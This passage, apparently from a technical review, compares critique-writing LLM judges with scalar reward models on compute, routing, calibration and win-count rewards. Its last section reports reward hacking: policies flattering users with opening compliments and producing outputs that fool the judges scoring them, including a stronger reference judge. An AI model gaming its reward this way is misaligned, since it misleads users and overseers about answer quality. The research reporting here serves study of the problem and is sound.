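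## What the written critique costs

A scalar reward model reads each answer once and returns a number. A critique-writing judge generates hundreds or thousands of tokens per critique, and voting multiplies that work because the judge writes several critiques of each answer and combines their scores. Suppose a developer wants to pick the best of 16 answers, and the judge writes 32 critiques of 500 tokens about each. The judge generates 16 × 32 × 500 = 256,000 tokens, while the scalar model needs only 16 forward passes (single runs through the network).

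A language model with P parameters performs about 2P arithmetic operations per token, whether it is reading or writing. If each prompt-and-answer pair is 500 tokens long, the scalar model processes 8,000 tokens, and a judge of the same size does 32 times as much arithmetic for its critiques alone. The difference in time is usually larger, because a model can read all the tokens of an answer in parallel but has to write a critique one token at a time. With enough hardware, the 32 votes can run in parallel, but each still takes 500 sequential steps.

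Pairwise judging adds further computation, because n answers form n(n − 1)/2 pairs. Comparing every pair takes 120 comparisons for 16 answers and 4,950 for 100. Judging each pair in both orders, to cancel out position bias, doubles these numbers.

### Measured time and hardware

Wu and colleagues provide the cleanest timing comparison because the same network can judge with or without reasoning, which rules out differences in model size. Their 8-billion-parameter model took 0.12 seconds to judge without reasoning and 27 seconds when it reasoned first, about 230 times as long. *RLBFF* (2025) reports a roughly hundredfold difference in both training and use. Its team used scalar models to compare different training data and trained a critique-writing judge only on the best mix, so the slower training also limited how many designs they could try.

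In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured the compute a reasoning judge used in a full reinforcement learning run. They treated the open model gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges to reproduce its scores. The policy ran on 32 A100 GPUs, and the reasoning judge needed another 32. A run of 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, so the judge alone used about 3,800 GPU-hours.

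A reasoning judge also took more compute to train, roughly 800 to 1,500 GPU-hours by the paper's figures, compared with 80 to 160 for a verdict-only judge. Most of the extra time went on reinforcement learning, which mainly taught the judge to finish its output in the right format. Malformed outputs fell from 5 to 10% before that stage to less than 1% after it. Because of the compute required, Liu and colleagues built reasoning judges with at most 8 billion parameters, although their verdict-only judges went up to 14 billion.

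The 8-billion-parameter judge agreed more closely with the reference judge when it wrote longer critiques, but the gains diminished. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, it scored 79.9 with critiques averaging 43 tokens, 86.0 with 200 and 89.3 with 982. The 14-billion-parameter judge, which gave only a verdict, scored 87.8. By this measure, a larger model achieves most of the accuracy with much less computation, though longer critiques made more difference when a policy was trained against the judge.

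Policy training took about six times as long with pairwise judges as with pointwise ones on the same hardware, so Liu and colleagues did not attempt larger pairwise experiments.

### The same compute spent on more solutions

A developer with a fixed budget could skip the judge and sample more solutions instead. In majority voting, also called self-consistency, a model solves a problem many times and returns its most common final answer. Singhi, Bansal and colleagues (2025), in *When To Solve, When To Verify*, compared this with critique-writing judges at equal compute. They used the same model to solve and to judge, so they could express the whole cost in units of one solution:

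cost = S × (1 + λV)

Generating S solutions and V critiques of each takes S(1 + λV) units of compute, where one unit is the compute needed to generate one solution and λ is the length of a critique relative to a solution. The fine-tuned judges wrote critiques about twice as long as the solutions, so λ was about 2. Generating 16 solutions and 32 critiques of each therefore takes about 16 × 65 = 1,040 units, which is enough to generate 1,040 solutions for a majority vote instead.

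Comparisons that count only solutions hide this. With 32 critiques per solution, a fine-tuned Llama judge matched majority voting using a quarter as many solutions, which sounds efficient. But each judged solution cost 65 times as much as an unjudged one, so the total was about 16 times higher. Using fewer critiques brought the multiple down to eight. These are the crossover points for each model and test:

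| Model | Test | Compute needed to match majority voting | Gain with more compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned judge | MATH | 8× | 3.8% at 128× |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fine-tuned judge | AIME 2024 | 16× | Nearly double at 256× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, fine-tuned judge | MATH | 64× | 5.4% at 512× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted judge | MATH | 4× | 1.7% at 64× |
| Llama-3.3-70B, prompted judge | GPQA-Diamond | Not given | 2.5% at 256× |
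| QwQ-32B, prompted judge | AIME 2025 | 4× | 2.5% at 16× |

At low budgets, majority voting does better in every case. On MATH it stops improving at around 128 solutions, and after that extra compute only helps if something can pick out correct answers that are in the minority. The judge's advantage was largest on the hardest MATH problems, where it solved up to 30% more than majority voting. Some of the smaller gains are uncertain because the samples were small. Singhi and colleagues used 64 GPQA questions, so a gain of 2.5% is fewer than two questions.

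A better judge also needs less compute. The fine-tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama matched the version that was only prompted while using up to 16 times less compute. The best number of solutions grew in proportion to compute to the power 0.57, and the best number of critiques per solution to the power 0.39. With ten times the compute, a developer should therefore sample about 3.7 times as many solutions and about 2.5 times as many critiques of each.

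These results apply only to tasks where different responses can give the same final answer. Majority voting doesn't work for essays, because no two are identical. A developer choosing among chat answers therefore needs some kind of reward model, and the relevant comparison is between one that writes critiques and a scalar one.

Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, added a scalar model to the comparison, though again on problems with definite answers. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the Bradley-Terry loss and compared it with Heimdall, a 32-billion-parameter judge that writes critiques. The comparison covers the arithmetic and time needed to sample 32 solutions to one problem from AIME 2025, a math competition, and then judge them. The judge wrote one critique per solution for the arithmetic figure and two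 for the timing.

| Step | Arithmetic operations | Time on one H100 GPU |
|---|---|---|
| Writing 32 solutions | 2.0 × 10¹⁶ | 1,434 s |
| Scoring them with the scalar model | 4.1 × 10¹⁴ | 1.66 s |
| Judging them with Heimdall | 3.1 × 10¹⁶ | 3,424 s |

Heimdall needs about 76 times as much arithmetic as the scalar model, mostly because it is about 21 times as large. It also takes more than 2,000 times as long, or about 1,000 times as long per critique, and its size explains much less of that gap.

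Picking the solution that the scalar model scored highest out of 32 gave 60.8% accuracy on AIME 2025, below the 66.6% of majority voting. Combining the two methods gave 69.1%. The combination averages the scores of all solutions that reach the same answer, then subtracts a penalty from answers that few solutions reached. It beat Heimdall by 6.1 points with a compute budget equivalent to about eight solutions, and by 2.5 points with a budget equivalent to 16. Heimdall, which also took the vote into account, pulled ahead only when the budget exceeded the equivalent of about 35 solutions and it wrote more than one critique of each. A smaller critique-writing judge might have overtaken the combined method at a lower budget, but Montgomery and colleagues did not test one.

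In November 2026 it was still unclear whether a written critique is worth the extra tokens. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) studies a verifier that either certifies an answer or declines to give one. The verifier wrote 44,761 tokens per problem on average, as many as eight or nine solutions from Qwen3-14B at 5,284 tokens each. Including the tokens it read, it used the equivalent of 19 solutions. Over three runs, the verifier certified 105 answers, of which 92 were right (87.6%), while majority voting got 29 of 35 right (82.9%). The three runs covered the same problems, so the verifier's lead amounts to fewer than two answers in 35. With a different voting setting, majority voting was right on 37 of the 39 problems it answered (94.9%), so which method is more accurate depends on how the votes are counted.

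### A pointwise judge trained on pairs

The simplest way to reduce computation is to stop comparing answers in pairs. A developer can compare each new answer with a few fixed ones, or train a judge that scores answers one at a time. The pointwise version of J1 was trained to score single answers using preference pairs, by comparing one score with another. *IRPM* (Song, Xie and colleagues, 2026) compares groups of scores instead.

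For each training pair, their judge writes four critiques of the chosen answer and four of the rejected one, each ending in a score from 0 to 10. A critique earns +1 if it scores the chosen answer above the rejected answer's average, or the rejected answer below the chosen answer's average, and −1 otherwise. Suppose the chosen answer gets 8, 7, 7 and 4, and the rejected one gets 7, 6, 4 and 3. The averages are 6.5 and 5, so training discourages the critique that gave the chosen answer a 4 and the one that gave the rejected answer a 7, and encourages the other six. When annotators strongly preferred one answer, the score must be above or below the other answer's average by at least a full point to earn +1.

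Song and colleagues also tried rewarding each critique with its average Bradley-Terry probability of ranking the pair correctly. That reward keeps rising as the scores move apart, and training collapsed.

One paper timed its judge against a scalar model and RM-R1, a pairwise judge. All three were built on Qwen3-32B and trained on the same data. Each then supplied rewards for the same reinforcement learning run.

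| Reward model | Training it | Reinforcement learning | Total | Judging time per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar, Bradley-Terry | 21 h | 38 h | 59 h | 133 s |
| RM-R1 (pairwise) | 60 h | 108 h | 168 h | 560 s |
| IRPM (pointwise) | 82 h | 47 h | 129 h | 210 s |

IRPM takes longer to train than the pairwise judge but saves 61 hours in every reinforcement learning run that uses it. Compared with the scalar model, it adds only nine hours to a run. That is much less than the 230-fold difference in time per verdict would suggest, because generating answers and updating the policy's weights also take time, whichever reward model is used.

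The saving comes with some loss of accuracy. With 32 billion parameters and the same data, a pairwise judge scored 84.3% on RM-Bench and IRPM scored 79.6%. IRPM did better on JudgeBench, with 74.6% to the pairwise judge's 71.1%. A scalar model scored lower than IRPM on both, with 74.3% on RM-Bench and 68.9% on JudgeBench. When Song and colleagues compared smaller versions of IRPM and the pairwise judge with the same number of critiques in training, the pairwise judge scored 0.9 to 1.9 points higher on average.

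A pointwise judge can also give two answers the same score, which a pairwise judge that must pick a winner cannot do. IRPM gave tied scores on 8.2% of test pairs. Averaging the scores from two critiques per answer cut ties to 2.3%, and averaging eight cut them to 0.5%, but the extra critiques use some of the compute that pointwise scoring saves.

Dropping the critique would save far more computation, but an 8-billion-parameter IRPM judge trained to output only a score did worse than the version that writes critiques, by 1.1 points on RM-Bench and 3.6 on JudgeBench.

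### Distilling verdicts into a scalar model

Distillation means training a small model to reproduce the output of a larger system. A developer can run a compute-heavy judge once, on the training data, and then use a small scorer that needs much less compute. Skywork-Reward-V2 was trained in a similar way, since other language models produced most of its labels.

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (2025) measures what distillation saves. Its system, Weaver, combines 33 scalar reward models and prompted judges, giving more weight to those it estimates to be more accurate. When choosing among 100 solutions from Llama-3.3-70B, Weaver averaged 87.7% accuracy on four sets of math, science and general knowledge questions, compared with 72.2% for majority voting.

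Weaver estimates the probability that each solution is correct. The team trained a scorer with about 400 million parameters to predict this probability directly from the question and solution. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the scorer kept 98.2% of Weaver's performance and added only 0.57% to the compute used to write the solutions. The team reports a 99.97% saving in compute, but the totals given for each question, 35.35 and 1.01 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of operations), imply only 97%, possibly because the second total includes writing the solutions.

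However, the team trained the scorer on 80% of the data for a single task and tested it on the other 20%. The result therefore doesn't show how well it scores unfamiliar questions, where scalar models tend to fail. The teachers were also a mixture of scalar models and judges, so the experiment does not isolate how well a scalar model can learn from written critiques. The scorer gives no reasons for its scores, so a developer who wants reasons still has to run a judge.

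### Calling the judge only when needed

Most comparisons are easy, and a scalar model gets them right. In *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model with a scalar head and sent the pairs it was uncertain about to the far larger DeepSeek-R1.

A scalar reward model can be uncertain about a pair of answers because they are about equally good, in which case a stronger judge helps little, or because the pair is unlike anything in the training data. Xu and colleagues send pairs of the second kind to a stronger judge. They detect these pairs by measuring how far a pair's hidden state lies from those of the training pairs. Their scalar model takes both answers as input together and outputs the difference in reward. The uncertainty of an ordinary Bradley-Terry score is harder to define because the score has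 no fixed zero point.

The table shows accuracy when the model passes on its most uncertain pairs and when it passes on the same number of randomly chosen pairs. The times are for the uncertain pairs.

| Benchmark | Pairs passed to DeepSeek-R1 | Uncertain pairs | Random pairs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | None | 87.3% | 87.3% | 107 s |
| RewardBench | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 245 s |
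| RewardBench | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 609 s |
| RewardBench | All | 92.3% | 92.3% | 1,113 s |
| RM-Bench | None | 68.0% | 68.0% | 518 s |
| RM-Bench | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 1,113 s |
| RM-Bench | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% | 3,007 s |
| RM-Bench | All | 88.1% | 88.1% | 5,642 s |

On RewardBench, sending the most uncertain 9.2% of pairs to DeepSeek-R1 was as accurate as sending a random 42.5%. In reinforcement learning, sending 18% of comparisons to DeepSeek-R1 gave the trained policy a win rate of 29.8% on Arena-Hard, compared with 28.1% using the scalar model alone. The measured times are a rough guide to computation because they depend partly on the remote server's limit of 200 requests a minute.

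The method misses errors that the scalar model makes with confidence. On RM-Bench, with 44.1% of pairs passed to DeepSeek-R1, accuracy was within half a point of DeepSeek-R1's own on the easy comparisons, but 65.3% against 78.9% on the hard ones. A scalar model that has learned to reward style can prefer a more polished wrong answer with low uncertainty.

Wu and colleagues do the routing inside one network. Their model gives a quick verdict, then reasons further only if the probabilities of "A" and "B" are close and other tokens also have noticeable probability. The 8-billion-parameter version used 22.5% fewer tokens on average than always reasoning, with no loss of accuracy. The model kept its quick verdict in 5,687 of 14,632 test cases, and 214 of those verdicts were wrong. Reasoning would have corrected only 64 of those errors.

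The saving depends heavily on the questions. It was 39% of tokens on RewardBench, 22% on RM-Bench and only 6% on JudgeBench, where the model's confidence was rarely high enough to stop early. A router that always chose the right mode would score 90.3% on JudgeBench, while the actual router scored 73.0%. Not all of that gap can be closed, since even two independent random guesses would include a right answer 75% of the time.

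## How fine-grained and calibrated the scores are

Best-of-N only needs a reward model that puts the best answer first. Reinforcement learning also depends on how far apart the scores are. Under GRPO, a group of answers with equal scores teaches the policy nothing. Suppose a policy writes four answers that differ slightly in quality:

| Scores | Advantages under GRPO |
|---|---|
| 7, 7, 7, 7 | 0, 0, 0, 0 |
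| 7, 7, 7, 8 | −0.58, −0.58, −0.58, +1.73 |
| 6.9, 7.1, 7.2, 7.8 | −1.04, −0.45, −0.15, +1.64 |

With the scores in the second row, the policy learns which answer is best but treats the other three as equally bad. With those in the third, it learns the whole order. (These figures use the population standard deviation. The earlier example with eight outputs used the sample version, which gives slightly smaller advantages.)

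Finer scores help only if they reflect real differences in answer quality. GRPO divides score differences by the group's standard deviation, so scores of 7.00, 7.00, 7.00 and 7.01 produce the same advantages as 7, 7, 7 and 8. A scalar reward model almost never gives two answers the same score, so it nearly always provides a training signal, but part of that signal may be magnified noise.

### Ties

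Song and colleagues' pointwise judge can use decimals between 0 and 10, yet it still gives some pairs of answers equal scores. It tied on 5.0% of pairs from RewardBench and 11.3% of pairs from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, with its tie rates on the other benchmarks falling between these. Averaging the scores from two critiques per answer raised accuracy across four benchmarks from 77.2% to 79.6%, and averaging eight raised it to 81.4%.

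Song and colleagues think ties are a key reason averaging helps so much, but on RM-Bench ties explain less than half of the gain. Averaging eight critiques cut ties from 5.1% to 0.3%. Because a tie counts as half right, breaking those ties could add at most 2.4 points. Accuracy rose by 5.2 points, so averaging also corrected some wrong verdicts.

Many ties come from the way developers read the score. A judge that grades from 1 to 9 assigns a probability to each of the nine scores, but its text output normally shows only the most probable one. The expected score uses them all:

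expected score = 1 × P(1) + 2 × P(2) + … + 9 × P(9)

A judge's text output can be 7 for two answers even when their expected scores differ. If the judge gives the first answer a 7 with probability 0.6 and an 8 with probability 0.4, the expected score is 7.4. If it gives the second a 7 with probability 0.9 and a 6 with probability 0.1, the expected score is 6.9.

*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) measures how much information the text output loses. When GPT-4o graded RewardBench answers without writing a critique, its most probable scores for the two answers tied on 17% of pairs, and Llama-3.1-8B's tied on 35%. On those tied pairs, the expected score picked the better answer 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama.

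When the scale had 99 possible scores instead of nine, GPT-4o's ties rose to 20% of pairs and Llama's fell only to 24%, perhaps because the models strongly favour a few round numbers. Expected scores rounded to the nearest whole number on the same 99-point scale tied on only 3% of pairs for GPT-4o and 7% for Llama.

### Why a critique makes the probabilities collapse

The expected score is less useful after a critique. Wang, Zhang and Choi had four language models grade single answers from RewardBench, with and without writing a brief explanation first. Three were general models, and the fourth, Prometheus-2, was built for judging. The table shows their accuracy in picking the better answer of each pair.

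| Judge | Critique, most probable score | Critique, expected score | No critique, most probable score | No critique, expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 87.4% | 84.0% | 88.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.6% | 72.7% | 72.2% | 79.3% |
| Mistral-7B | 60.4% | 63.8% | 62.7% | 72.1% |
| Prometheus-2-7B | 64.3% | 64.6% | 66.0% | 75.2% |

For Llama, switching to the expected score added 7.1 points without a critique but only 3.1 with one. The critique had narrowed the judge's probability distribution over scores. On the nine-point scale, the standard deviation of GPT-4o's scores for an answer averaged about 0.8 points without a critique and 0.3 with one.

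This narrowing follows from the order in which the judge writes. In the cable-subscription problem, a critique may conclude that the bundle costs $16 and that the proposed saving is therefore wrong. After that sentence, "No" is almost the only verdict that fits. The judge might have been unsure before it wrote the critique, but sampling one line of reasoning has settled the matter. Its overall probability of answering "Yes" is an average over all the critiques it could have written:

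P("Yes") = average over critiques c of P("Yes" | c)

Suppose three quarters of a judge's critiques end with a 0.98 probability of "Yes" and the rest with 0.02. The overall probability of "Yes" is 0.74. A yes-or-no verdict with probability p has variance p(1 − p), which is 0.192 here. After any single critique, the variance is 0.020. The other 0.173 comes from differences between critiques, so a score based on one critique leaves out about 90% of the judge's uncertainty.

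Trained judges show the same pattern. In *RRC*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a pointwise judge on HelpSteer3 and recorded the probability of a positive verdict after each critique. That probability was below 0.1 in 42.3% of cases, above 0.9 in 46.0%, and in between in the remaining 11.7%.

Writing a critique can improve a judge's verdicts even when it narrows the judge's probabilities. When Llama-3.1-8B compared two answers directly and named the better one, it scored 74.2% with a critique and 68.6% without. GPT-4o did slightly better without one, at 90.5% against 88.6%. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that comparing two answers is hard for a small model, so it gains more from the reasoning than it loses from the narrower probabilities. Their judges had no further training for the experiment and wrote one short critique each, so the results are weak evidence about judges trained to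 reason at length.

### Recovering the lost uncertainty

Averaging over several critiques brings back intermediate scores. If each critique ends near 0 or 1, eight critiques give roughly nine possible averages, from 0 to 1 in steps of one eighth. Detecting small differences takes many more critiques. Suppose a judge would accept one answer in 74% of its critiques and another in 64%. It would take about 170 critiques of each answer before the expected difference was twice its standard error. Every critique takes more compute, so few developers could do this during reinforcement learning. A verdict-only judge gives a graded probability in one pass, but loses any benefit of the reasoning.

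Developers often run pairwise judges in both answer orders to cancel position bias, so using the probabilities from both orders requires no extra runs. Wang, Zhang and Choi had Llama write a critique and then choose between the first answer, the second answer and a tie. Accuracy on RewardBench was 56.7% when they took the most probable verdict in each order and then combined the two, and 73.1% when they averaged the probabilities from the same two critiques before choosing a winner. When the two verdicts disagree, the judge evidently gives the correct one a higher probability much of the time.

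### The verdict's probability as a reward

In *Crossing the Reward Bridge*, Su, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether a soft (graded) reward trains a better policy than a binary one. Their verifier reads a question, an expert's reference answer and the last line of the policy's response, then states whether the two answers match. It doesn't write a critique first, so its probabilities aren't narrowed by one. The binary reward is the verdict, 1 or 0, and the soft reward is the probability of a match.

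One verifier was a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, and the other was a 7-billion-parameter model trained on the first one's verdicts. Each verifier supplied rewards for training a 7-billion-parameter policy with three reinforcement learning algorithms. The table shows the policy's accuracy on 6,000 college-level exam questions from many subjects.

| Algorithm | 7B verifier, binary | 7B verifier, soft | 72B verifier, binary | 72B verifier, soft |
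|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 27.3% | 31.2% | 26.6% | 30.3% |
| RLOO | 28.1% | 30.0% | 28.4% | 30.6% |
| REINFORCE++ | 29.1% | 29.0% | 30.3% | 28.8% |

The soft reward helped with two of the algorithms and made no difference or slightly hurt results with the third. On school math, soft and binary rewards gave nearly equal results with every algorithm. Su and colleagues suspect that the verifier is almost certain about most math answers, which would make the soft reward nearly binary too. The soft reward would then add information only when the verifier is uncertain.

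A verdict's probability also measures the judge's confidence rather than the answer's quality. If an answer is slightly but unmistakably better than a reference answer, a pairwise judge can be 99% sure that it wins, and a vastly better answer can't score much higher. An expected score on a rating scale can show more of this difference, provided the judge uses enough of the scale.

### Calibration

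A judge is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. Of all the verdicts to which it gives a probability of 80%, about 80% should be right. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), groups verdicts into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy:

ECE = sum over bins of (share of verdicts in the bin) × |average confidence − accuracy|

Suppose a judge gives 60 verdicts with 95% confidence and gets 80% of them right, and another 40 with 60% confidence and gets 60% right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 15 points and zero. The expected calibration error (ECE) weights each gap by its share of the verdicts, so it is 0.6 × 15 = 9 points.

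A judge can have a low ECE without being useful. *Know What You Don't Know* (2025) points out that a model can reach an ECE of zero by always reporting its average accuracy as its confidence. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), penalises this. A judge that always reports 75% and is right 75% of the time has an ECE of zero but a Brier score of 0.19, while a perfect judge would score zero on both.

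For a scalar reward model, only differences between scores can be calibrated, because a single Bradley-Terry score has no fixed zero and so is not a probability that the answer is good. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) recommends a separate calibration step for uses such as routing and safety filters. The logistic function converts the difference between two scores into a probability that one answer is preferred to the other, but training can distort the scale. Most pairs have only one label, which the loss treats as certain, so doubling every score lowers the loss on every pair that the model already ranks correctly. How much the scores stretch depends on factors such as the number of passes through the data and the learning rate.

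A common correction fits two constants, a and b, on pairs with known labels:

confidence = σ(a × score difference + b)

If a score difference of 2 implies 88% confidence but such verdicts are right only 75% of the time, multiplying the difference by 0.55 before converting it to a probability corrects the figure. Using the same positive multiplier for every prompt leaves GRPO and best-of-N unchanged, because it changes neither the advantages nor the ranking. The correction matters when a developer sets a cutoff or decides which cases to send to a stronger judge.

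*WildReward* (2026) applies this correction to a reward model that learned ordered ratings from real chatbot conversations. The model's ECE was 2.76% on RM-Bench's normal comparisons. The constants came from half of those comparisons and the test used the other half, so calibration could be much worse on other material.

A developer can also train the model to predict a probability for each possible rating. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) does this for a pointwise judge that writes no critique. Training raises the probability that a rating drawn for the chosen answer is higher than one drawn for the rejected answer. If the chosen answer gets an 8 with probability 0.6 and a 7 with probability 0.4, and the rejected answer gets a 7 with probability 0.7 and a 6 with probability 0.3, the chosen answer's rating is higher with probability 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72.

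The spread of the predicted ratings indicates how confident the model is, with a wider spread meaning more doubt. Preference pairs show only which answer is better, so a second version also learned from labels of good, normal or bad for each answer, which tie the ratings to an absolute scale of quality. With the extra labels, accuracy on RewardBench fell at all four model sizes, from 91.3% to 88.9% at 32 billion parameters, but average accuracy on the other benchmarks rose by up to one point.

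*Calibrated Preference Learning* (2026) finds that more accurate reward models tend to be better calibrated on RewardBench 2, though the correlation differs between domains.

None of these studies tests a scalar model and a critique-writing judge on the same benchmark. The closest evidence is the mean squared error that Wang, Zhang and Choi report, which equals the Brier score when every pair has a clear winner. When GPT-4o compared two answers, its error was always lowest without a critique. Llama's error was lower with a critique, at 0.187 on RewardBench compared with 0.214 without one. A critique can evidently improve calibration if it makes the verdicts accurate enough to justify the confidence it adds.

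### Rewards from counted wins

*RRC*, published in August 2026, shares some authors with GRAM but avoids using the probability as a reward. Wang, Zhu and colleagues first trained a scalar model and a critique-writing pairwise judge from the same 3-billion-parameter Llama model, using the same HelpSteer3 labels. The judge ranked answers much more accurately than the scalar model on RM-Bench and JudgeBench, but only the judge was also trained on the annotators' written reasons.

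Most of that lead disappeared when the two models supplied rewards for GRPO. The judge's reward was the probability that a new answer beats a reference answer, which the current policy writes by always taking the most probable token. On AlpacaEval2, a language model compares the policy's answers to 805 requests with GPT-4's answers. Training with the judge gave a win rate of 31.4%, against 30.5% with the scalar model. With 8-billion-parameter reward models, the win rates were 35.8% and 33.2%, respectively.

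Wang, Zhu and colleagues attribute the problem to the collapsed probabilities and use win counts instead. In their first method, the judge compares every pair of the policy's eight answers, and each answer's reward is proportional to the number of others it beats.

The comparisons may form a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Each answer then has one win, so the three give GRPO no training signal. To resolve cycles, the judge votes several times on each pair, and the Kemeny rule picks the ranking that contradicts the fewest votes. Suppose the votes are 7 to 1 for A over B, 6 to 2 for B over C, and 5 to 3 for C over A. The ranking A, B, C contradicts 1 + 2 + 5 = 8 votes. Every other ranking contradicts at least 10, so the rule picks A, B, C.

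Finding the best ranking gets slow as the number of answers grows, so *RRC* uses a shortcut. It accepts the most lopsided result first, which here is A over B, and then B over C. Together these put A above C, overruling the narrow vote for C. The shortcut does not always find the best ranking, but it gives one without cycles. Without this step, the win rate on AlpacaEval2 was 0.6 points lower with the smaller judge and 1.9 points lower with the larger one.

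In the second method, the judge compares each new answer with a set of fixed answers to the same prompt, called anchors, and the reward is proportional to the number of anchors the new answer beats. A reference policy writes the anchors before training. If the current policy wrote them, they would improve along with it, and the reward for an unchanged answer would fall. No cycles can arise, because the method never compares new answers with one another. With eight new answers and eight anchors, it needs 64 comparisons, while comparing all pairs of new answers needs 28. Anchors save comparisons only when there are fewer than half as many anchors as new answers.

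These are the results for an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy that reasons before it answers, trained with 8-billion-parameter reward models:

| Reward | AlpacaEval2 | ArenaHardV2 | WildBench | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar score | 33.2 | 7.4 | 49.8 | 42.0 |
| Verdict probability after a critique | 35.8 | 7.8 | 48.3 | 41.2 |
| Verdict probability, no critique | 35.1 | 8.0 | 50.1 | 43.6 |
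| Wins against the other new answers | 38.7 | 9.0 | 56.6 | 46.4 |
| Wins against anchors | 39.4 | 11.0 | 58.1 | 47.8 |
| Wins against anchors, eight votes each | 41.3 | 11.2 | 59.8 | 48.6 |

Counting wins gave better results on every benchmark. A win rate from 805 requests has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the smaller gaps on AlpacaEval2 could be due to chance. The overall gain is unlikely to be, because it was consistent across benchmarks. More anchors and more votes helped further, with diminishing returns, and performance levelled off or dipped slightly at 256 anchors.

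The extra computation does not explain the gain. Wang, Zhu and colleagues gave the probability-based reward the same number of judgments and averaged the probabilities, which should have restored the intermediate values. With the smaller judge, the policy trained on this averaged reward reached 30.1% on AlpacaEval2, while the policy trained by counting wins among the new answers reached 36.4%. Averaging over critiques can therefore recover a graded score without producing a better policy.

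The improvement from win-based rewards could come mainly from the variety of opponents rather than from avoiding collapsed probabilities. Win-based rewards compare each answer with seven or eight different opponents, while the probability-based reward, and apparently its averaged version, uses one reference answer. When every probability is close to 0 or 1, averaging the probabilities over eight opponents gives almost the same result as counting wins and dividing by eight. Averaging probabilities over the same opponents would show whether counting adds anything. Converting the scalar model's scores into ranks would also be a useful test, since the scalar policy might improve as well.

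Counting wins also discards information about how much better one answer is than another. Wang, Zhu and colleagues argue that the rewards reflect these differences, but a complete ranking of eight answers always gives 7, 6, 5 and so on down to 0 wins. Under GRPO, the advantages then run from +1.53 to −1.53 in equal steps, even if the answers are almost equally good. Anchors avoid this problem because similarly good answers tend to beat the same anchors. But a policy that improved enough to beat all eight anchors every time would again get equal rewards and learn nothing.

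The scale of the rewards also matters once a developer adds a second reward. When the policy reasons before answering, *RRC* multiplies the number of wins by 0.1 and adds 1 if the response has the right format. Results were stable for multipliers from 0.05 to 0.5 and got worse above 1. Large multipliers may hurt because they make the format reward too small by comparison to have much effect. This is more likely than the explanation Wang, Zhu and colleagues give, unstable normalisation, because GRPO cancels any change that scales all the rewards equally.

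Even when policies are trained on judges' verdicts instead of their probabilities, a reasoning judge is not always the better choice. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained story-writing policies this way in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*. The reasoning judges were more accurate than the verdict-only judges on fixed data, but they usually produced worse policies.

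## What happens when a model is trained against each judge

Reinforcement learning trains a policy to produce answers that the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. Suppose a judge ranks 95% of a fixed set of answer pairs correctly but always gives the higher score to an answer that opens with a compliment to the user. If few answers in the set do this, the flaw barely affects the judge's accuracy. But a policy trained against this judge will open more and more of its answers with compliments, because those answers get a high reward, until the judge is wrong about many of the answers it scores. In this failure, called reward hacking, the policy's reward keeps rising while its answers stop improving or get worse.

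Detecting reward hacking requires a second measure of quality that does not supply the rewards. Two studies from 2026 used a reference judge, a stronger model whose verdicts count as correct. The reference judge labels the training data for smaller judges, which then supply the rewards. It also grades the resulting policies. If a policy's score from its own judge rises while its score from the reference judge falls, the policy is hacking its judge.

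### A reference judge that reasons

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (March 2026), Liu and colleagues used OpenAI's open reasoning model gpt-oss-120b as the reference judge. It scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters learned to predict the scores. The verdict-only judges learned to output the score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to imitate the reference judge's reasoning along with its scores, and then went through GRPO with this reward:

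reward = 1 − (predicted score − reference score)² / 81

A judge that predicts 7 when the reference score is 9 earns 0.95, and an output without a valid score earns −1.

Each judge then supplied rewards for up to 1,200 steps of GRPO. The policies were instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, and the reference judge graded their answers to 1,000 new prompts.

On fixed data, the two kinds of judge scored similarly on the agreement scale described earlier, with 87.8 for the 14-billion-parameter verdict-only judge and 85.9 for the 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge. They behaved very differently in policy training. Most policies trained against a verdict-only judge eventually got its top score of 9, but by the end of training the reference judge scored all of them poorly. With larger judges, the reference judge's scores peaked higher and declined later, but the policies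 still hacked the judge they were trained against. A penalty for drifting from the starting model didn't prevent the hacking either.

Policies trained against reasoning judges of 4 and 8 billion parameters scored well with both their own judge and the reference judge. The reference judge's scores rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster. Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that the policies got these scores with outputs that fool language model judges, including the reference judge. The Llama policy also scored 89.6% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard-V2, judged by GPT-4.1, slightly ahead of the much larger DeepSeek-R1 at 89.2%.

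Policies hacked both kinds of judge, in the ordinary sense of the term. The verdict-only judges had weaknesses that the reference judge did not share, so the hacking showed up in its scores. The reasoning judges had apparently learned to judge so much like the reference judge that they shared its weaknesses, so the hacking could not be detected from its scores.

Liu and colleagues also tested several variants of the judges. The table shows how well each variant agreed with the reference judge on fixed data and how the reference judge scored the policies trained against each variant.

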